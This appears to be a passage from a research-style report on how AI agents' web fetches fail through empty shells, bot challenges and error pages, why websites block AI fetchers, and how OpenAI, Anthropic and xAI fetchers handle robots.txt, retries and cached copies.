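- The text resembles what the same site returns for a random address. The detector lists every run of three consecutive words in each page, and divides the number of runs that both pages share by the number that occur in either. A result of 0.3 or more counts as a match.
- The fetcher requested a deeper page and the server redirected it to the homepage.

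The length check would flag the shop's page if it contained only "Loading", and the redirect check would flag it if the shop's old returns page now redirected to the homepage.

Zhang compared this combination with three detectors that read the text. The first was Qwen3-32B, a large language model that received a description of the seven types but no examples. The second was a simple statistical text classifier that learns which words and character strings are typical of bad responses. The third was a much smaller language model that Zhang trained on labelled responses.

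| Detector | Recall, all bad responses | Recall, real pages only | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text length alone | 76% | 81% | 7% |
| Length, random address and redirect combined | 86% | 79% | 6% |
| Large language model without training | 57% | 50% | 6% |
| Text classifier | 91% | 87% | 13% |
| Small language model with training | 82% | 82% | 13% |

The 86% makes the combination look better than it would be in practice. Of the 99 bad responses in this test, 31 came from random addresses that Zhang made up, and the random-address check is very good at catching those. On the 68 real pages, the combination did about as well as text length alone, with slightly fewer false alarms. A developer who wants to avoid the extra request to each site could start with the length check and lose little.

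A large language model did worse than a character count at detecting shells. It caught only a third of them and labelled most as content, apparently because their menus, footers and titles made them look like real pages.

The text classifier had the highest recall, but it raised more than twice as many false alarms as the combination and flagged 27% of the good pages among the ExpertQA sources. When Zhang capped each detector's false-alarm rate at 5%, the combination caught 84% of bad responses, the small language model 76% and the text classifier 69%. Zhang set these thresholds on the test responses, so the comparison is only a rough guide, but it gives no reason to prefer the more complicated detectors.

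The combination missed 14 bad responses. Nine were shells with enough menu or licence text to pass the length check, including sports pages that load their scores with a script. An assistant could read several thousand characters of such a page without finding the score.

### When rendering is worth the wait

Rendered fetches are slow, so an agent would ideally use them only when the static response is bad. Zhang simulated this on 920 pages that had returned a 200. The results per 100 pages were:

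| Policy | Pages with content | Bad static pages used unnoticed | Pages rendered | Average time per page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never render | 74.3 | 25.7 | 0 | 2.5 seconds |
| Render only flagged pages | 81.4 | 7.8 | 19.6 | 5.8 seconds |
| Render every page | 80.3 | 0 | 100 | 20.6 seconds |

Fetching the 100 pages one after another would take an agent about 4 minutes without rendering, 10 minutes if it rendered only the flagged pages, and 34 minutes if it rendered everything. Rendering only the flagged pages also gets slightly more content than rendering everything, because some pages work only in a static fetch. The browser may fail to load them, or the site may block the browser.

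The table also shows that rendering is a limited remedy. Of the 19.6 pages that the detector flags, 17.9 are bad and 1.7 are false alarms. After rendering, 8.8 of the 19.6 have their main content and 10.8 still don't. For those 10.8, the detector's benefit is that it lets the agent look for another source or tell the user that it doesn't have the page.

The zero for rendering every page is misleading for the same reason. It counts only the bad static responses that the agent used, and an agent that renders every page uses no static responses. But 19.7 of every 100 pages it renders also have no usable content, and an agent that trusts whatever the browser returns will treat them as usable. An agent should therefore check rendered pages too.

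The 7.8 pages that go undetected are 30% of the bad ones, more than the 14% that a recall of 86% would suggest. The true number is probably lower, because the simulation leaves out the random addresses, which are easy to catch, and uses the first model's labels, which mark some good pages as bad.

Rendering can help with open refusals too. Of the pages that refused the static request, 43.5% returned a 200 to the browser, though some of those responses will be challenges or shells. Rendering doesn't help a fetcher that cannot run scripts, such as Anthropic's.

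### How empty pages distort research

Researchers who download cited pages to check them run into the same problem as agents. Zhang tested 6,156 claim-source pairs from ExpertQA for silent drift, where the source supported the claim in 2023 but the live page no longer does. A language model compared each claim with the 2023 passage and then with the most similar part of the current page.

Suppose the source is a journal article and the publisher now sends robots a challenge page with status 200. The language model finds no support for the claim there, so the study records the article as changed, although its text may be the same as in 2023.

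Unusable responses were common enough to change the result substantially. When Zhang accepted every 200 response as a page, 274 of 1,254 pairs (21.9%) appeared to have drifted. But 217 of those 274 responses were unusable: 96 were error, substitute or parked pages, 73 were blocks or challenges, and 48 were shells or partial pages. Without the unusable responses, 57 of 981 pairs (5.8%) had drifted. The simple detector removed most of the error and gave 10.2%. Part of the gap between 21.9% and 5.8% may come from mistakes by the model that judged drift, which was given a different set of pages each time.

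The error can also change which AI system looks worst. Some of ExpertQA's answers used sources from Google, and others used Sphere, a fixed collection of web pages. When drift was measured by status codes alone, a system that read sources from Sphere before writing its answer had the highest rate, at 33.3%. Once Zhang excluded the unusable pages, that system's rate fell to 6.2%, and a system that wrote its answer first and then looked for sources in Sphere had the highest rate, at 10.3%. The corrected rates rest on between 6 and 26 cases per system, so they don't establish a new ranking, but they show that a comparison based on status codes would partly measure how easily robots can download each system's sources.

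Discarding bad pages keeps them out of an analysis but can leave some kinds of site underrepresented. *Verified Misguidance* (2026), an audit of citations by AI search systems, rejects pages whose text is too short or matches known bot-blocking messages. It retrieved 58.3% of 396,670 addresses. Forums and question-and-answer sites failed most often, mainly because of Cloudflare's bot blocking, and news sites failed least often. The audit's results are therefore less representative of the forum posts that AI systems cite than of the news articles.

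Zhang recommends that such studies publish how many of their fetches ended in each outcome, and how much of the main result depends on status-200 responses that nobody inspected. Few web studies report even explicit refusals. Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann (2026), in *Detecting Bot Detection*, reviewed 81 papers whose researchers had visited websites with automated browsers, and found that 83% did not mention blocking and only 5% reported how often it happened. They also measured blocking, but counted only responses with status 403, 429 or 503, so a challenge page with status 200 would have counted as a success.

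## Why do websites refuse AI agents, and who is affected?

When a site refuses a fetcher, the block may come from the owner, the CDN, or a default setting the owner has never looked at. The agent usually can't tell which. A shop might be glad to serve an assistant that its CDN has misclassified as an attacker, whereas a newspaper that wants payment has refused on purpose.

### The layers of refusal

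The mildest refusal is a rule in robots.txt, because a fetcher that ignores it still gets the page. AI companies disagree about whether their fetchers have to follow such rules.

A site's terms of service can also forbid automated visits. No software enforces this contract with the site's users, but the owner can sue over a breach or close a customer's account. Amazon relied on its terms in September 2026, when it blocked Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, from its shop. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that customers who sent Muse there saw a pop-up saying that an unauthorised agent was violating conditions they had agreed to.

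Other rules take effect before any content leaves the server. The server or CDN compares the request's user-agent header with a list of names and its IP address with a list of networks, and returns a 403 error if either matches. An owner may refuse every address that belongs to a data centre, since many robots but few customers connect from one. Owners can also limit the number of requests from each address. A fetcher that serves thousands of people from a few addresses can exceed that limit even if each person wants only one page.

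If a visitor looks suspicious but matches no list, the CDN may send a challenge page. A fetcher that can't run scripts will often fail the challenge, even if the site's owner would have welcomed it.

Login and payment walls stop people as well as robots. HTTP has reserved a status code for payment, 402, since 1992. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (Marro, Chan and colleagues, 2026) notes that the code never caught on because websites came to depend on advertising and subscriptions instead. Many newspapers send everyone the first paragraphs of an article with a 200 status, which signals success, so an agent may mistake the opening for the whole article.

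### How one setting can close a source

An owner can close a site to an AI company by editing a line of robots.txt. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2026) found 26 reputable news sites that had given PerplexityBot partial access and then barred it completely in July 2024. A month earlier, news reports had accused Perplexity, an AI search company, of ignoring robots.txt.

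A provider can block AI access to many more sites at once. In July 2025, Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default on sites that newly joined its network, unless the owner allowed them. Previously, AI companies could crawl these sites unless the owner blocked them. If the shop at example.com had moved to Cloudflare that summer for faster page loads, it could have dropped out of some AI answers without anyone at the shop giving the setting much thought.

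Cloudflare's defaults matter because so many sites use its network. Gundelach and colleagues looked up the server addresses of the million most popular domains, and 40% of the addresses they could match to an owner belonged to Cloudflare. Its share was only 14.5% among the top thousand domains. Smaller sites rely on it more, probably because it has free and cheap plans. The free plans include bot detection by default.

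The defaults changed again in 2026. On 1 July, Cloudflare replaced its single block with separate controls for search, agent and training robots (*Your site, your rules*, 2026). From 15 September, according to Begeek's *Cloudflare renforce la protection des sites contre les IA* (2026), new sites would allow search by default but restrict training and AI agents on pages with adverts. Under that rule, an assistant could still read the shop's returns page, which has no adverts, but might be blocked from a newspaper article with adverts.

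Some robots don't fit these categories. Google uses Googlebot for both search and AI, and *Cloudflare’s AI Crawler Rules Can Block Googlebot* (Southern, 2026) warned that a site that blocked training could end up blocking Google's search crawler too. In August, Cloudflare introduced a feature that rewrites a site's robots.txt to match the owner's dashboard settings (Rijo, 2026, *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training*). On 15 September, Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) announced an "Accountable" designation for crawlers, under a model shared with Apple, Google and Microsoft, so that owners could disallow training and still appear in search results.

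A developer who tested an agent's sources in June 2026 could therefore have got different results by October, even if no site owner had deliberately changed anything. Lacsina's *Millions of websites could start blocking AI bots today* reported on the new rules' possible reach the day they began, but nobody seems to have published a count of the sites that actually started blocking bots.

### How many sites refuse

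Some kinds of site are much more likely than others to bar AI robots in robots.txt. The table compares OpenAI's training crawler, GPTBot, with ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages for users. The figures for popular sites come from *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025), those for news and misinformation sites from Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues, and those for start-ups from *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026).

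| Sites | Date | Bar GPTBot | Bar ChatGPT-User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Million most popular | August and September 2025 | 10.6% | 6.5% |
| Thousand most popular | August and September 2025 | 25.2% | not given |
| Reputable news | May 2025 | 52.5% | 45.3% |
| Misinformation | May 2025 | 4.8% | under 3% |
| Start-up companies | 2026 | 1.9% | not given |

Across the web, site owners object less to fetchers than to training crawlers, but news publishers block both at similar rates. Start-ups block almost no robots, even though the study counted a site as blocking a robot if it barred that robot from any one of six test pages. Start-ups usually want to appear in AI answers. Of the 18 that blocked a training crawler, 15 allowed all three AI search crawlers in the study.

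Some websites refuse only certain AI crawlers. *Web Crawler Restrictions* found news outlets that barred the popular AI crawlers except one, whose company had a licensing agreement with the outlets. Two assistants that both obey robots.txt can therefore have access to different newspapers.

The rules in a site's robots.txt file are only requests. To measure how often sites actually block robots, Gundelach and colleagues visited the homepages of the 10,000 most popular sites in February and March 2026. They used automated versions of Chromium and Firefox, each with and without a visible window, and counted a 403, 429 or 503 response as a "soft block". Chromium without a window met soft blocks on 15.2% of the sites, and the other three setups on 6.8% to 7.2%.

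Those percentages understate how often working sites refuse, because more than a fifth of the 10,000 addresses gave no usable response due to DNS and connection failures. Among sites that either sent a page or refused, the soft-block rate is about 21.5% for the windowless Chromium and 10% for the others.

Some of these sites may have refused for reasons unrelated to robots. Of the 1,554 sites that refused at least one of the four browsers, 919 sent a response containing the mark of a known bot-detection service. Another 353 refused some browsers and not others, which suggests they were reacting to the browser. The remaining 282 refused every browser they responded to, perhaps because of the visitor's location or a server fault. Gundelach and colleagues attribute the refusals in the first two groups, 82% of the sites, to bot detection.

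The choice of CDN mattered far more than a site's popularity. At least one browser was blocked on 37% of sites using Cloudflare, 26% of those using Akamai and 5% of those using Google's network. Of the 110 Akamai sites where a browser was blocked, 103 returned a generic error page that didn't identify who had blocked it. An agent that receives such a page can't easily distinguish a refusal from a broken server, so it has little basis for deciding whether to try again later.

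This is indirect evidence about AI agents, because all the visits came from one German data centre, went only to homepages, and used no AI company's name. A fetcher that identifies itself as ChatGPT-User may succeed more often on sites that allow that name and less often on sites that block it.

### The publishers' case and the users' case

Publishers object that AI companies use their work without paying and without sending readers back. Begeek describes a web where most traffic no longer comes from people, which breaks an old bargain between websites, advertising, subscriptions and visibility. Publishers let search engines copy their pages because the search engines sent visitors in return. An AI answer can replace that visit, and Pew found that only about 1% of users click a link in Google's AI summaries. At that rate, a publisher pays for the reporting but gets few of the people who read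 the summary.

Websites also object to the load that agents put on their servers. Marro and colleagues, who want websites to admit agents, accept that even useful agents can overwhelm a site if enough people use them. Load is probably a better argument against crawlers, which may download a whole site, than against a fetcher that requests one page. The argument about lost visits is stronger against the fetcher, because the user might otherwise have opened the page.

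Shops have different worries, since an agent may still bring them a sale. Amazon's spokesperson compared Meta's Muse assistant to a food delivery app, which has to respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. According to Constantin, Amazon also objected that Muse doesn't identify itself, that it appears to store customers' login details, and that agents bypass the personalised parts of Amazon's shopping pages. Meta had said at launch that Muse cannot see passwords or payment methods. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) describes the dispute as part of a larger fight over who controls the relationship with the customer.

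Supporters of agents argue that a customer who may open a page and click a button may also use software to do it. Marro and colleagues add that blanket blocking stops tools that help disabled people use websites. In court, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sided with Perplexity against Amazon. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, supported EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026).

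Much of the disagreement is about whether an agent is more like a browser or a delivery app. A browser doesn't choose what its user buys, and websites don't negotiate with browser makers over each purchase. A delivery app belongs to a business that acts as an intermediary between the shop and the customer and has its own interests. A shopping agent resembles both, because it follows the customer's instructions but may choose the product.

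### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity makes a browser, Comet, with an optional AI agent that can shop for the user. Before the launch, Amazon told Perplexity that its agents were not allowed in the Amazon store. In October 2025, Amazon's lawyer accused Perplexity of refusing to be open about the agent and demanded that it leave the store (Kaba, 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist*). Amazon sued the next month under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law.

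In March 2026 a district court issued a preliminary injunction, an order that would have kept the agent out while the case continued. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals suspended the order and then, on 4 August, overturned it.

The appeal depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers. Perplexity's Comet browser runs on the customer's machine. When given a task, its agent takes screenshots of the page, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions for its next step. Only the browser exchanges data with Amazon. Perplexity compared this to Apple's Safari browser filling in a customer's address at checkout. Amazon replied that Perplexity's servers direct the agent, and that an agent that acts by itself does far more than a browser.

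In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, Judge Smith (2026) wrote for the court that the customer is the one who accesses Amazon, using the agent as a tool. Because the hacking law is mainly a criminal statute, the court resolved doubts about its meaning against liability. The court also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary customers criminals for using the agent.

The ruling covers only the meaning of "access" in these two laws, on the facts before the court, and it doesn't stop Amazon from regulating access through its terms of service. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) points out that claims in contract, tort and intellectual property remain possible. It also advises AI companies to avoid direct connections between their own systems and other people's websites. A fetcher such as ChatGPT-User makes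 such a connection, so the ruling protects it much less than it protects Comet.

The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had also filed a brief urging the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the hacking law, according to the institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*.

The Ninth Circuit left its decision in place on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported. On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law. According to Constantin, Amazon also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The accusation could matter a good deal if it concerns how the agent works, because the court left open how it would rule on a different record. No ruling on the amended complaint had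 appeared by early December 2026.

### Does obeying refusals leave an agent with worse sources?

Sites that refuse AI robots are, on average, better sources than sites that don't. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which assesses news sites by hand, to select 3,369 sites rated high for factual reporting and credibility, and 710 misinformation sites rated low. They then searched each site's robots.txt for rules about 63 AI robots.

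Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable sites and 9.1% of the misinformation sites completely barred at least one AI robot. Misinformation sites are also less likely to have the file. Among all working sites, the figures are 57.8% and 6.7%. From September 2023, the share of reputable sites barring an AI robot rose from 23% to half by January 2024, while the share of misinformation sites rose from 4.6% to 9.2% by May 2025.

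Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues argue that popularity alone doesn't explain the difference. Of the 14 most popular misinformation sites they could check, 10 placed no limits on AI robots. But they didn't account for a publisher's size or how it earns money. A large newspaper with subscribers has more to protect than a small site that wants its claims to spread, so accuracy may have little to do with the choice to limit AI robots.

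The difference is much smaller for enforced blocks. The researchers requested each homepage under a neutral name and then under two names associated with Anthropic's crawlers. About a quarter of each group refused ClaudeBot (24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites). For the older name Anthropic-AI, the rates were 18.0% and 10.2%. Only about 3% of misinformation sites bar ClaudeBot in robots.txt, so most of those that refuse it do so without listing the rule there. Their hosting companies or CDNs may be refusing it by default, though the study didn't test this.

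The skew is therefore mostly a problem for agents that obey robots.txt. Suppose a search returns pages from 90 reputable sites and 10 misinformation sites, and the agent follows the rules for ChatGPT-User. It loses about 45% of the reputable sites and almost none of the others, which leaves around 50 reputable sites and 10 misinformation sites. The misinformation share rises from 10% to about 17%.

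A real agent may do better than the one in this example. The example assumes that sites that refuse agents are as likely to appear in the results as sites that don't, and that the agent treats all the remaining pages alike. Search engines rank pages, some AI companies have licences with publishers, and about half of the reputable sites stay open, so an open newspaper will often have the same story. The agent is worse off if a single newspaper broke the story, because the only open pages about it may be second-hand accounts.

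The evidence suggests that an agent can't treat the pages it is allowed to read as a fair sample of what publishers have written. The researchers didn't put questions to any AI system, and they make no claim about the accuracy of answers. The ratings lean towards English-language sites, and the data end in May 2025.

Even if a developer thought ignoring robots.txt was justified, it would not be a lasting solution, because a publisher can add an enforced block at any time. For the two Anthropic names, 230 of the reputable sites already had both a robots.txt refusal and an enforced block.

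### Proposed settlements

*Web Bot Auth*, a proposal under development at the IETF, would let websites verify who operates a robot. The AI company creates a pair of cryptographic keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other. Its fetcher signs each request with the secret key, and the website or CDN checks the signature with the published one. Another program could copy the name Claude-User but couldn't produce Anthropic's signature without its secret key. A site could then admit a fetcher it trusts without maintaining a list of its IP addresses.

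A valid signature identifies the operator but reveals little about what the operator will do with the page. A fraudster can sign requests from a newly registered domain, just as a look-alike shop can hold a valid certificate. If sites admit only well-known operators, a small developer's agent gains nothing by signing. The proposal also gives an agent's maker no reason to identify an agent that a site wants to keep out. According to Smith, the Amazon case centred on a dispute about this, because identifying the agent would have allowed Amazon to block it.

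Charging crawlers for each fetch addresses publishers' complaint about unpaid reuse. Marro and colleagues describe Cloudflare's Pay per Crawl, in which a recognised crawler requests a page and receives a "payment required" response. If the crawler identifies itself and agrees to the price, it gets the page, and an intermediary handles the payment.

This requires both sides to use the same intermediary, which not every small website will want to do. It also charges for pages the agent doesn't end up using, and an agent may open twenty pages to answer one question and use two of them. According to Constantin (2026), in *Cloudflare gives AI crawlers a September deadline to pay up*, Cloudflare has since moved towards paying publishers when their content shapes an AI answer. That fits the publishers' complaint better, but somebody has to decide which pages shaped an answer, and citations are an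 imperfect guide.

Marro and colleagues propose a file, *agent-permissions.json*, to specify what an agent may do once it is on a page, which signatures and payments do not cover. An agent would look for the file at a fixed address on each site, but a page can link to its own version, which replaces the general one. The file can set exact rules for parts of a page, such as banning clicks on a certain button, limiting posts to ten an hour, or requiring a person to approve an action first. It can also contain instructions in ordinary language and links to an API, an interface designed for programs.

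The shop could use such a file to let agents read its returns policy and fill in the returns form, while requiring the customer to approve the form before the agent submits it. It could then block only the agents that break these rules, though it would still have to detect them because the file doesn't enforce its rules. Two agents may also interpret the same instruction differently if it is written in ordinary language.

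The file also doesn't specify what an AI company may do with the text it collects. Other proposals cover that, such as AIPref, a standard for stating how others may use a site's data. Marro and colleagues expect their file to appeal to shops, research repositories and booking services, but accept that sites which depend on advertising may not want it. An agent that follows sites' rules is most likely to lose access to news sites. Many of these depend on advertising, so the file would probably help least with them.

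## How do commercial AI fetchers handle site rules, errors and old copies?

A site's owner can see the requests that reach the server but not what an AI service does with the page, and a user sees only the answer. In their November 2026 study, Chen and colleagues linked requests to answers by asking AI services about pages on servers they ran themselves.

### How the tests worked

The researchers built two websites with the same content to check whether a CDN affected the results. One was behind Cloudflare, with its caching turned off, and the other had no CDN. The findings matched on both sites, except for two kinds of simulated fault.

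Each test page contained codes that nobody could guess, and longer pages had five at different depths. If an answer contained the right code, the service must have read that part of the page. Each web address also carried a tag for the service under test, so the researchers could match requests in the server log to their questions even if a fetcher didn't identify itself.

The codes also show when a service reuses a saved copy of a page. Suppose the shop's returns page has one code at the top and another at the bottom. One account asks for the top code, and the log shows a fetch. A few minutes later, a second account asks for the bottom code. If the service answers correctly and the log shows no new request, the service must have kept a copy of the page, because the first answer didn't include the bottom code.

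The main tests used the APIs of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the company behind Grok. Google's tool gave unreliable results on the test sites, so the researchers tested it mostly on public pages. They also used free accounts to test ten consumer apps by hand, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity.

The OpenAI and Google models were small (GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite), whereas OpenAI's *Web search* guide recommends the larger GPT-6 Astra for new projects. The choice of model probably matters little for the findings about stored copies. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each reused pages across their own models, which suggests that each company's models share a fetching system. The choice could matter more for whether a model tries again after an error or tells the user that it couldn't read a page.

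Both test sites were new, and a service may treat an established newspaper differently. The researchers also tested from outside and couldn't see what happened between the fetch and the answer, so they could only guess at the reasons for some of the behaviour.

### Names, rules and repeated requests

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name in the request | ChatGPT-User | Claude-User | An ordinary Mac browser |
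| Requests robots.txt | No | Yes | None traced to xAI |
| Median page requests per question | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| IP addresses seen | 235 | 47 | 7,774 |
| Requests after a 403 or 404 | 1 | 1 | 4–14 |
| Requests after a 500 (server error) | 3–8 | 1 | 5–7 |

Claude-User read robots.txt just before its first page request and then cached the rules for about an hour. A new rule against Claude-User on the shop's site may therefore take up to an hour to have any effect. ChatGPT-User never requested the file. xAI's fetcher may have requested it undetected, because robots.txt requests carry no tag and xAI's requests look like a browser's. Of the ten consumer apps, only one clearly requested the file before its first page.

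Chen and colleagues conclude that OpenAI and xAI don't honour robots.txt. Their test supports a slightly weaker claim, because the file on both sites allowed every robot to read everything, so there was no ban to break. But the two companies' fetchers never read the file, so they could hardly obey it unless they got the rules from one of their company's other robots. The test also shows that Claude-User reads the file, but not that it obeys a ban.

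Evidence from real sites supports the conclusion about OpenAI. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT’s Fetch Bot* cites data from TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge for AI access. In the first half of 2026, according to that data, ChatGPT-User reached forbidden pages on nearly half of the European sites whose robots.txt named it.

Sites have little information they can use to identify and block xAI's fetcher. It doesn't give its own name, and it used a new IP address for almost every request, across about 1,260 networks. When the researchers checked 100 of these requests by hand, 38 came from hosting companies and 62 from internet or phone providers, so blocking data-centre addresses would miss most of them.

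xAI's six requests per question overlap in time, so they aren't all retries. OpenAI's fetcher does retry, but only when another attempt might help. It tried again after a 500, which may be a passing fault, and stopped after a 403 or 404. Anthropic's fetcher almost always stopped after one request. When the server failed twice and then sent the page, OpenAI's third request got it, but Anthropic's fetcher had already given up.

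An overloaded server can send a *Retry-After* header, which asks visitors to wait a stated time before trying again. When Chen and colleagues sent one asking for ten seconds, no service waited and then retried. OpenAI's fetcher retried too soon after a 503 (service unavailable) and didn't retry after a 429 (too many requests). The researchers describe this as every service failing to act on the header, but that seems a little harsh on Anthropic, because a fetcher that stops after one request adds no load to a struggling server, although the user doesn't get the page.

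The services also handled endless redirect loops differently. OpenAI's fetcher followed one redirect, Anthropic's followed nine, and xAI's made 57 to 77 requests. The researchers didn't test ordinary redirects, but if OpenAI's fetcher has the same limit for those, it would fail to retrieve a page that had moved twice.

### What the model receives

A service can download a page and still not use it. OpenAI's fetcher downloaded files in all eight formats the researchers tried, but its answers used only HTML (the usual format of web pages), plain text, JSON and PDF. It rejected Markdown, XML, CSV (a format for tables) and Word documents. Anthropic and xAI used all eight.

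Whether OpenAI's fetcher accepts a page depends on the *Content-Type* header, in which the server states the format of its response. When the researchers sent the same page labelled as five different formats, the fetcher accepted it as HTML or plain text and rejected it as Markdown, XML or CSV. It could therefore reject a shop's readable returns policy because the server labels it as Markdown. This is probably rare so far, because only 1.5% of the popular homepages the researchers checked could send Markdown, and they did so only on request. None of the fetchers the researchers could identify requested it.

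XML causes more trouble on real sites because the files that list a site's pages or latest articles are often written in XML. OpenAI's fetcher refused 98% of the public XML files in the study but read 95% of the plain text files.

None of the three services ran scripts, so none could read text that a script adds to the page. They also missed text already in the page's source if it was inside a block marked as a script. Many sites use such a block for a machine-readable summary of the page, written mainly for search engines in a format called JSON-LD. About 40% of the popular homepages had one. If the shop states its returns period only there, the model won't receive it, although these summaries often repeat what the page already says.

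Only xAI had trouble with long pages. On pages of 1 and 2 megabytes, its fetcher downloaded everything, but its answers contained only the codes from the first half megabyte and no warning that anything was missing. The median homepage in the study was 158 kilobytes, so this limit should mostly affect long documents.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's tools both found every code on pages of up to 2 megabytes. Anthropic's token use kept growing with page size, reaching about 760,000 tokens for the largest page, whereas OpenAI's levelled off. A newer version of Anthropic's tool, in which the model writes a small program to pick out the relevant text, used 8 to 22 times as many tokens as the older one. Leaving out irrelevant text should save tokens, but the questions in these tests needed codes from all over the page, so there was little to leave out. A failed fetch also used about as many tokens as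 a successful one.

A citation doesn't prove that the service read the page. In a test on 90 public homepages, xAI cited the homepage in nearly every answer, including the 46% of answers in which it told the user it couldn't read the page.

### Answers from old copies

In every completed trial, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI answered one customer's question using a page they had fetched for another customer. Among the apps, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral's Le Chat did this every time, and Grok did it in two of three trials. Gemini reused a page only within the same account, while DeepSeek, Qwen and Meta AI fetched the page again for each question.

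Sharing copies could leak private information if a page's content depends on a link meant for one person. The researchers tested several personalised links and found no leak, but they didn't test pages that rely on cookies, the small files that sites use to recognise a visitor.

A site can use the *Cache-Control* header to state how long others may keep a copy of its page. For example, "max-age=60" means a copy is fresh for one minute, and "no-store" means nobody should keep one. The researchers tried 19 settings and asked about each page again over the next 80 minutes. OpenAI kept every page for about 30 minutes regardless of the header, and xAI kept every page for the whole test.

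Anthropic also ignored the header until mid-October 2026. From 17 October, it refetched the researchers' no-store pages for every question but still reused stored copies of pages with the other settings. It was less consistent on public sites, where only 42% of its answers about no-store pages followed the instruction.

If a shop cuts its returns period from thirty days to fourteen, an assistant may keep saying thirty because it is using an old copy of the page. In the API tests, OpenAI began to give updated answers after about 30 minutes, while Anthropic and xAI gave old ones for a day or more. In a separate test, xAI had fetched the page again by about 33 hours. Anthropic kept ordinary web pages for more than three days. Asking OpenAI or xAI about a page often didn't change how long they kept their copy.

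In about 60% of the follow-up questions, OpenAI's fetcher downloaded the new version of the page but the answer still quoted the old one. Chen and colleagues suggest that the tool answers from its stored copy and replaces that copy with the new download for the next question. The shop's log might then show that ChatGPT-User had fetched the fourteen-day policy while ChatGPT was still giving a customer the thirty-day one.

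The researchers measured delays on real sites using eight public counters whose values only rise, such as the number of the latest block in a blockchain. They asked for the current values every 45 minutes for about three days. On most of the counters, Google's answers were almost current, while OpenAI's were about an hour old, xAI's about eight hours and Anthropic's about eleven. But for a counter from NIST, the US standards institute, most of Anthropic's answers came from a copy more than ten days old, although the page was marked no-store.

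Google did badly when its fetch failed. The model often gave a number anyway, and that number was typically more than a day old.

The results were similar for Anthropic on the 90 homepages, all of which change often. Its API reports when it fetched each page, and about 65% of its answers came from copies more than an hour old and 7% from copies more than a week old. For the other three services, the test couldn't reliably distinguish old answers from wrong ones.

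Adding a parameter to the end of a page's address, as in help.example.com/returns?x=1, can get a fresh copy. All three services treated the changed address as a new page and fetched it. This can fail because Anthropic ignores some parameters that marketers add to links, and some sites may respond differently to an unfamiliar address.

### How long does a repaired page stay broken?

The services also store errors. The researchers tested this by making a page return an error, asking the services about the page, repairing it and asking again later. Suppose the shop's returns page fails at noon, a customer of each service asks about it immediately, and the shop repairs it at 12:05. Based on the API tests, the table shows what the next customer to ask would probably see, assuming nobody else has asked since noon.

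| Service and error | 12:20 | 13:00 | 21:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, any error tested | The old error | The old error | The old error |
| OpenAI, any error tested | The old error | Usually the old error, despite a new fetch | Usually the old error, despite a new fetch |
| xAI, 403 or 503 | The repaired page | The repaired page | The repaired page |
| xAI, 404 | The old error | The old error | The old error |

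The test covered 403, 404 and 503 errors. Anthropic's fetcher never requested a repaired page again during the test, which lasted up to about 11 hours. OpenAI's fetcher sent no request for about 25 minutes, then fetched the repaired page, but in 70% of these trials the answer still quoted the original error. If the researchers' guess about OpenAI's stored copies is right, a second customer who asked soon afterwards would see the repaired page. Google isn't in the table because its tool had trouble with the test sites.

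Storing failures for a short time, as DNS does, saves a struggling server from repeated requests. But Anthropic's fetcher rarely retries, so one temporary failure could keep a page out of Claude's answers for the rest of the day. It isn't clear whether one customer's failed fetch affects other customers, because the tests of cache sharing used only working pages.

Caching is also a problem for any agent that decides whether a source is dead. A 404 from a fetch tool may be hours old, and retrying with the same tool will return the same cached error. The agent needs a check that bypasses the cache, or it may drop a working source.

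### The vendors' reasons

OpenAI says that robots.txt may not apply to ChatGPT-User because a person starts each visit. PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes* reports that the company's earlier documentation applied robots.txt to ChatGPT-User as well as its crawlers, and that OpenAI later removed the wording. Google gives the same reason for its own fetchers, which "generally ignore robots.txt rules". Perplexity does too, according to Search Engine Journal. Anthropic says that all its robots follow the file and won't try to bypass CAPTCHAs, the puzzles on some challenge pages. Chen and colleagues found nothing in xAI's documentation about whether its fetchers follow robots.txt.

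The argument is fairly strong when a user pastes in a link and asks for a summary, since a browser would have fetched the same page. I find it weaker when the model picks the pages, and weaker still when the service keeps the copy and uses it to answer other customers, which a browser doesn't do. The robots.txt standard doesn't settle the matter, because it sets rules for crawlers and includes nothing about fetches that a user starts.

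Anthropic says it stores copies to improve performance and reduce redundant requests. Fewer requests also help websites, since a page that a thousand people ask about may need to be fetched only once. But a publisher that charges per fetch would then be paid once for a thousand answers, and its log would show only one fetch.

Developers can turn off Anthropic's stored copies with a setting in newer versions of the tool, but the Classmethod writer couldn't find such a setting in the Claude app. OpenAI's *Web search* documentation for agents lists live internet access as the default, but Chen and colleagues' results suggest that this doesn't guarantee a new copy. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says in its *Web search* documentation that its tool answers from a stored snapshot by default.

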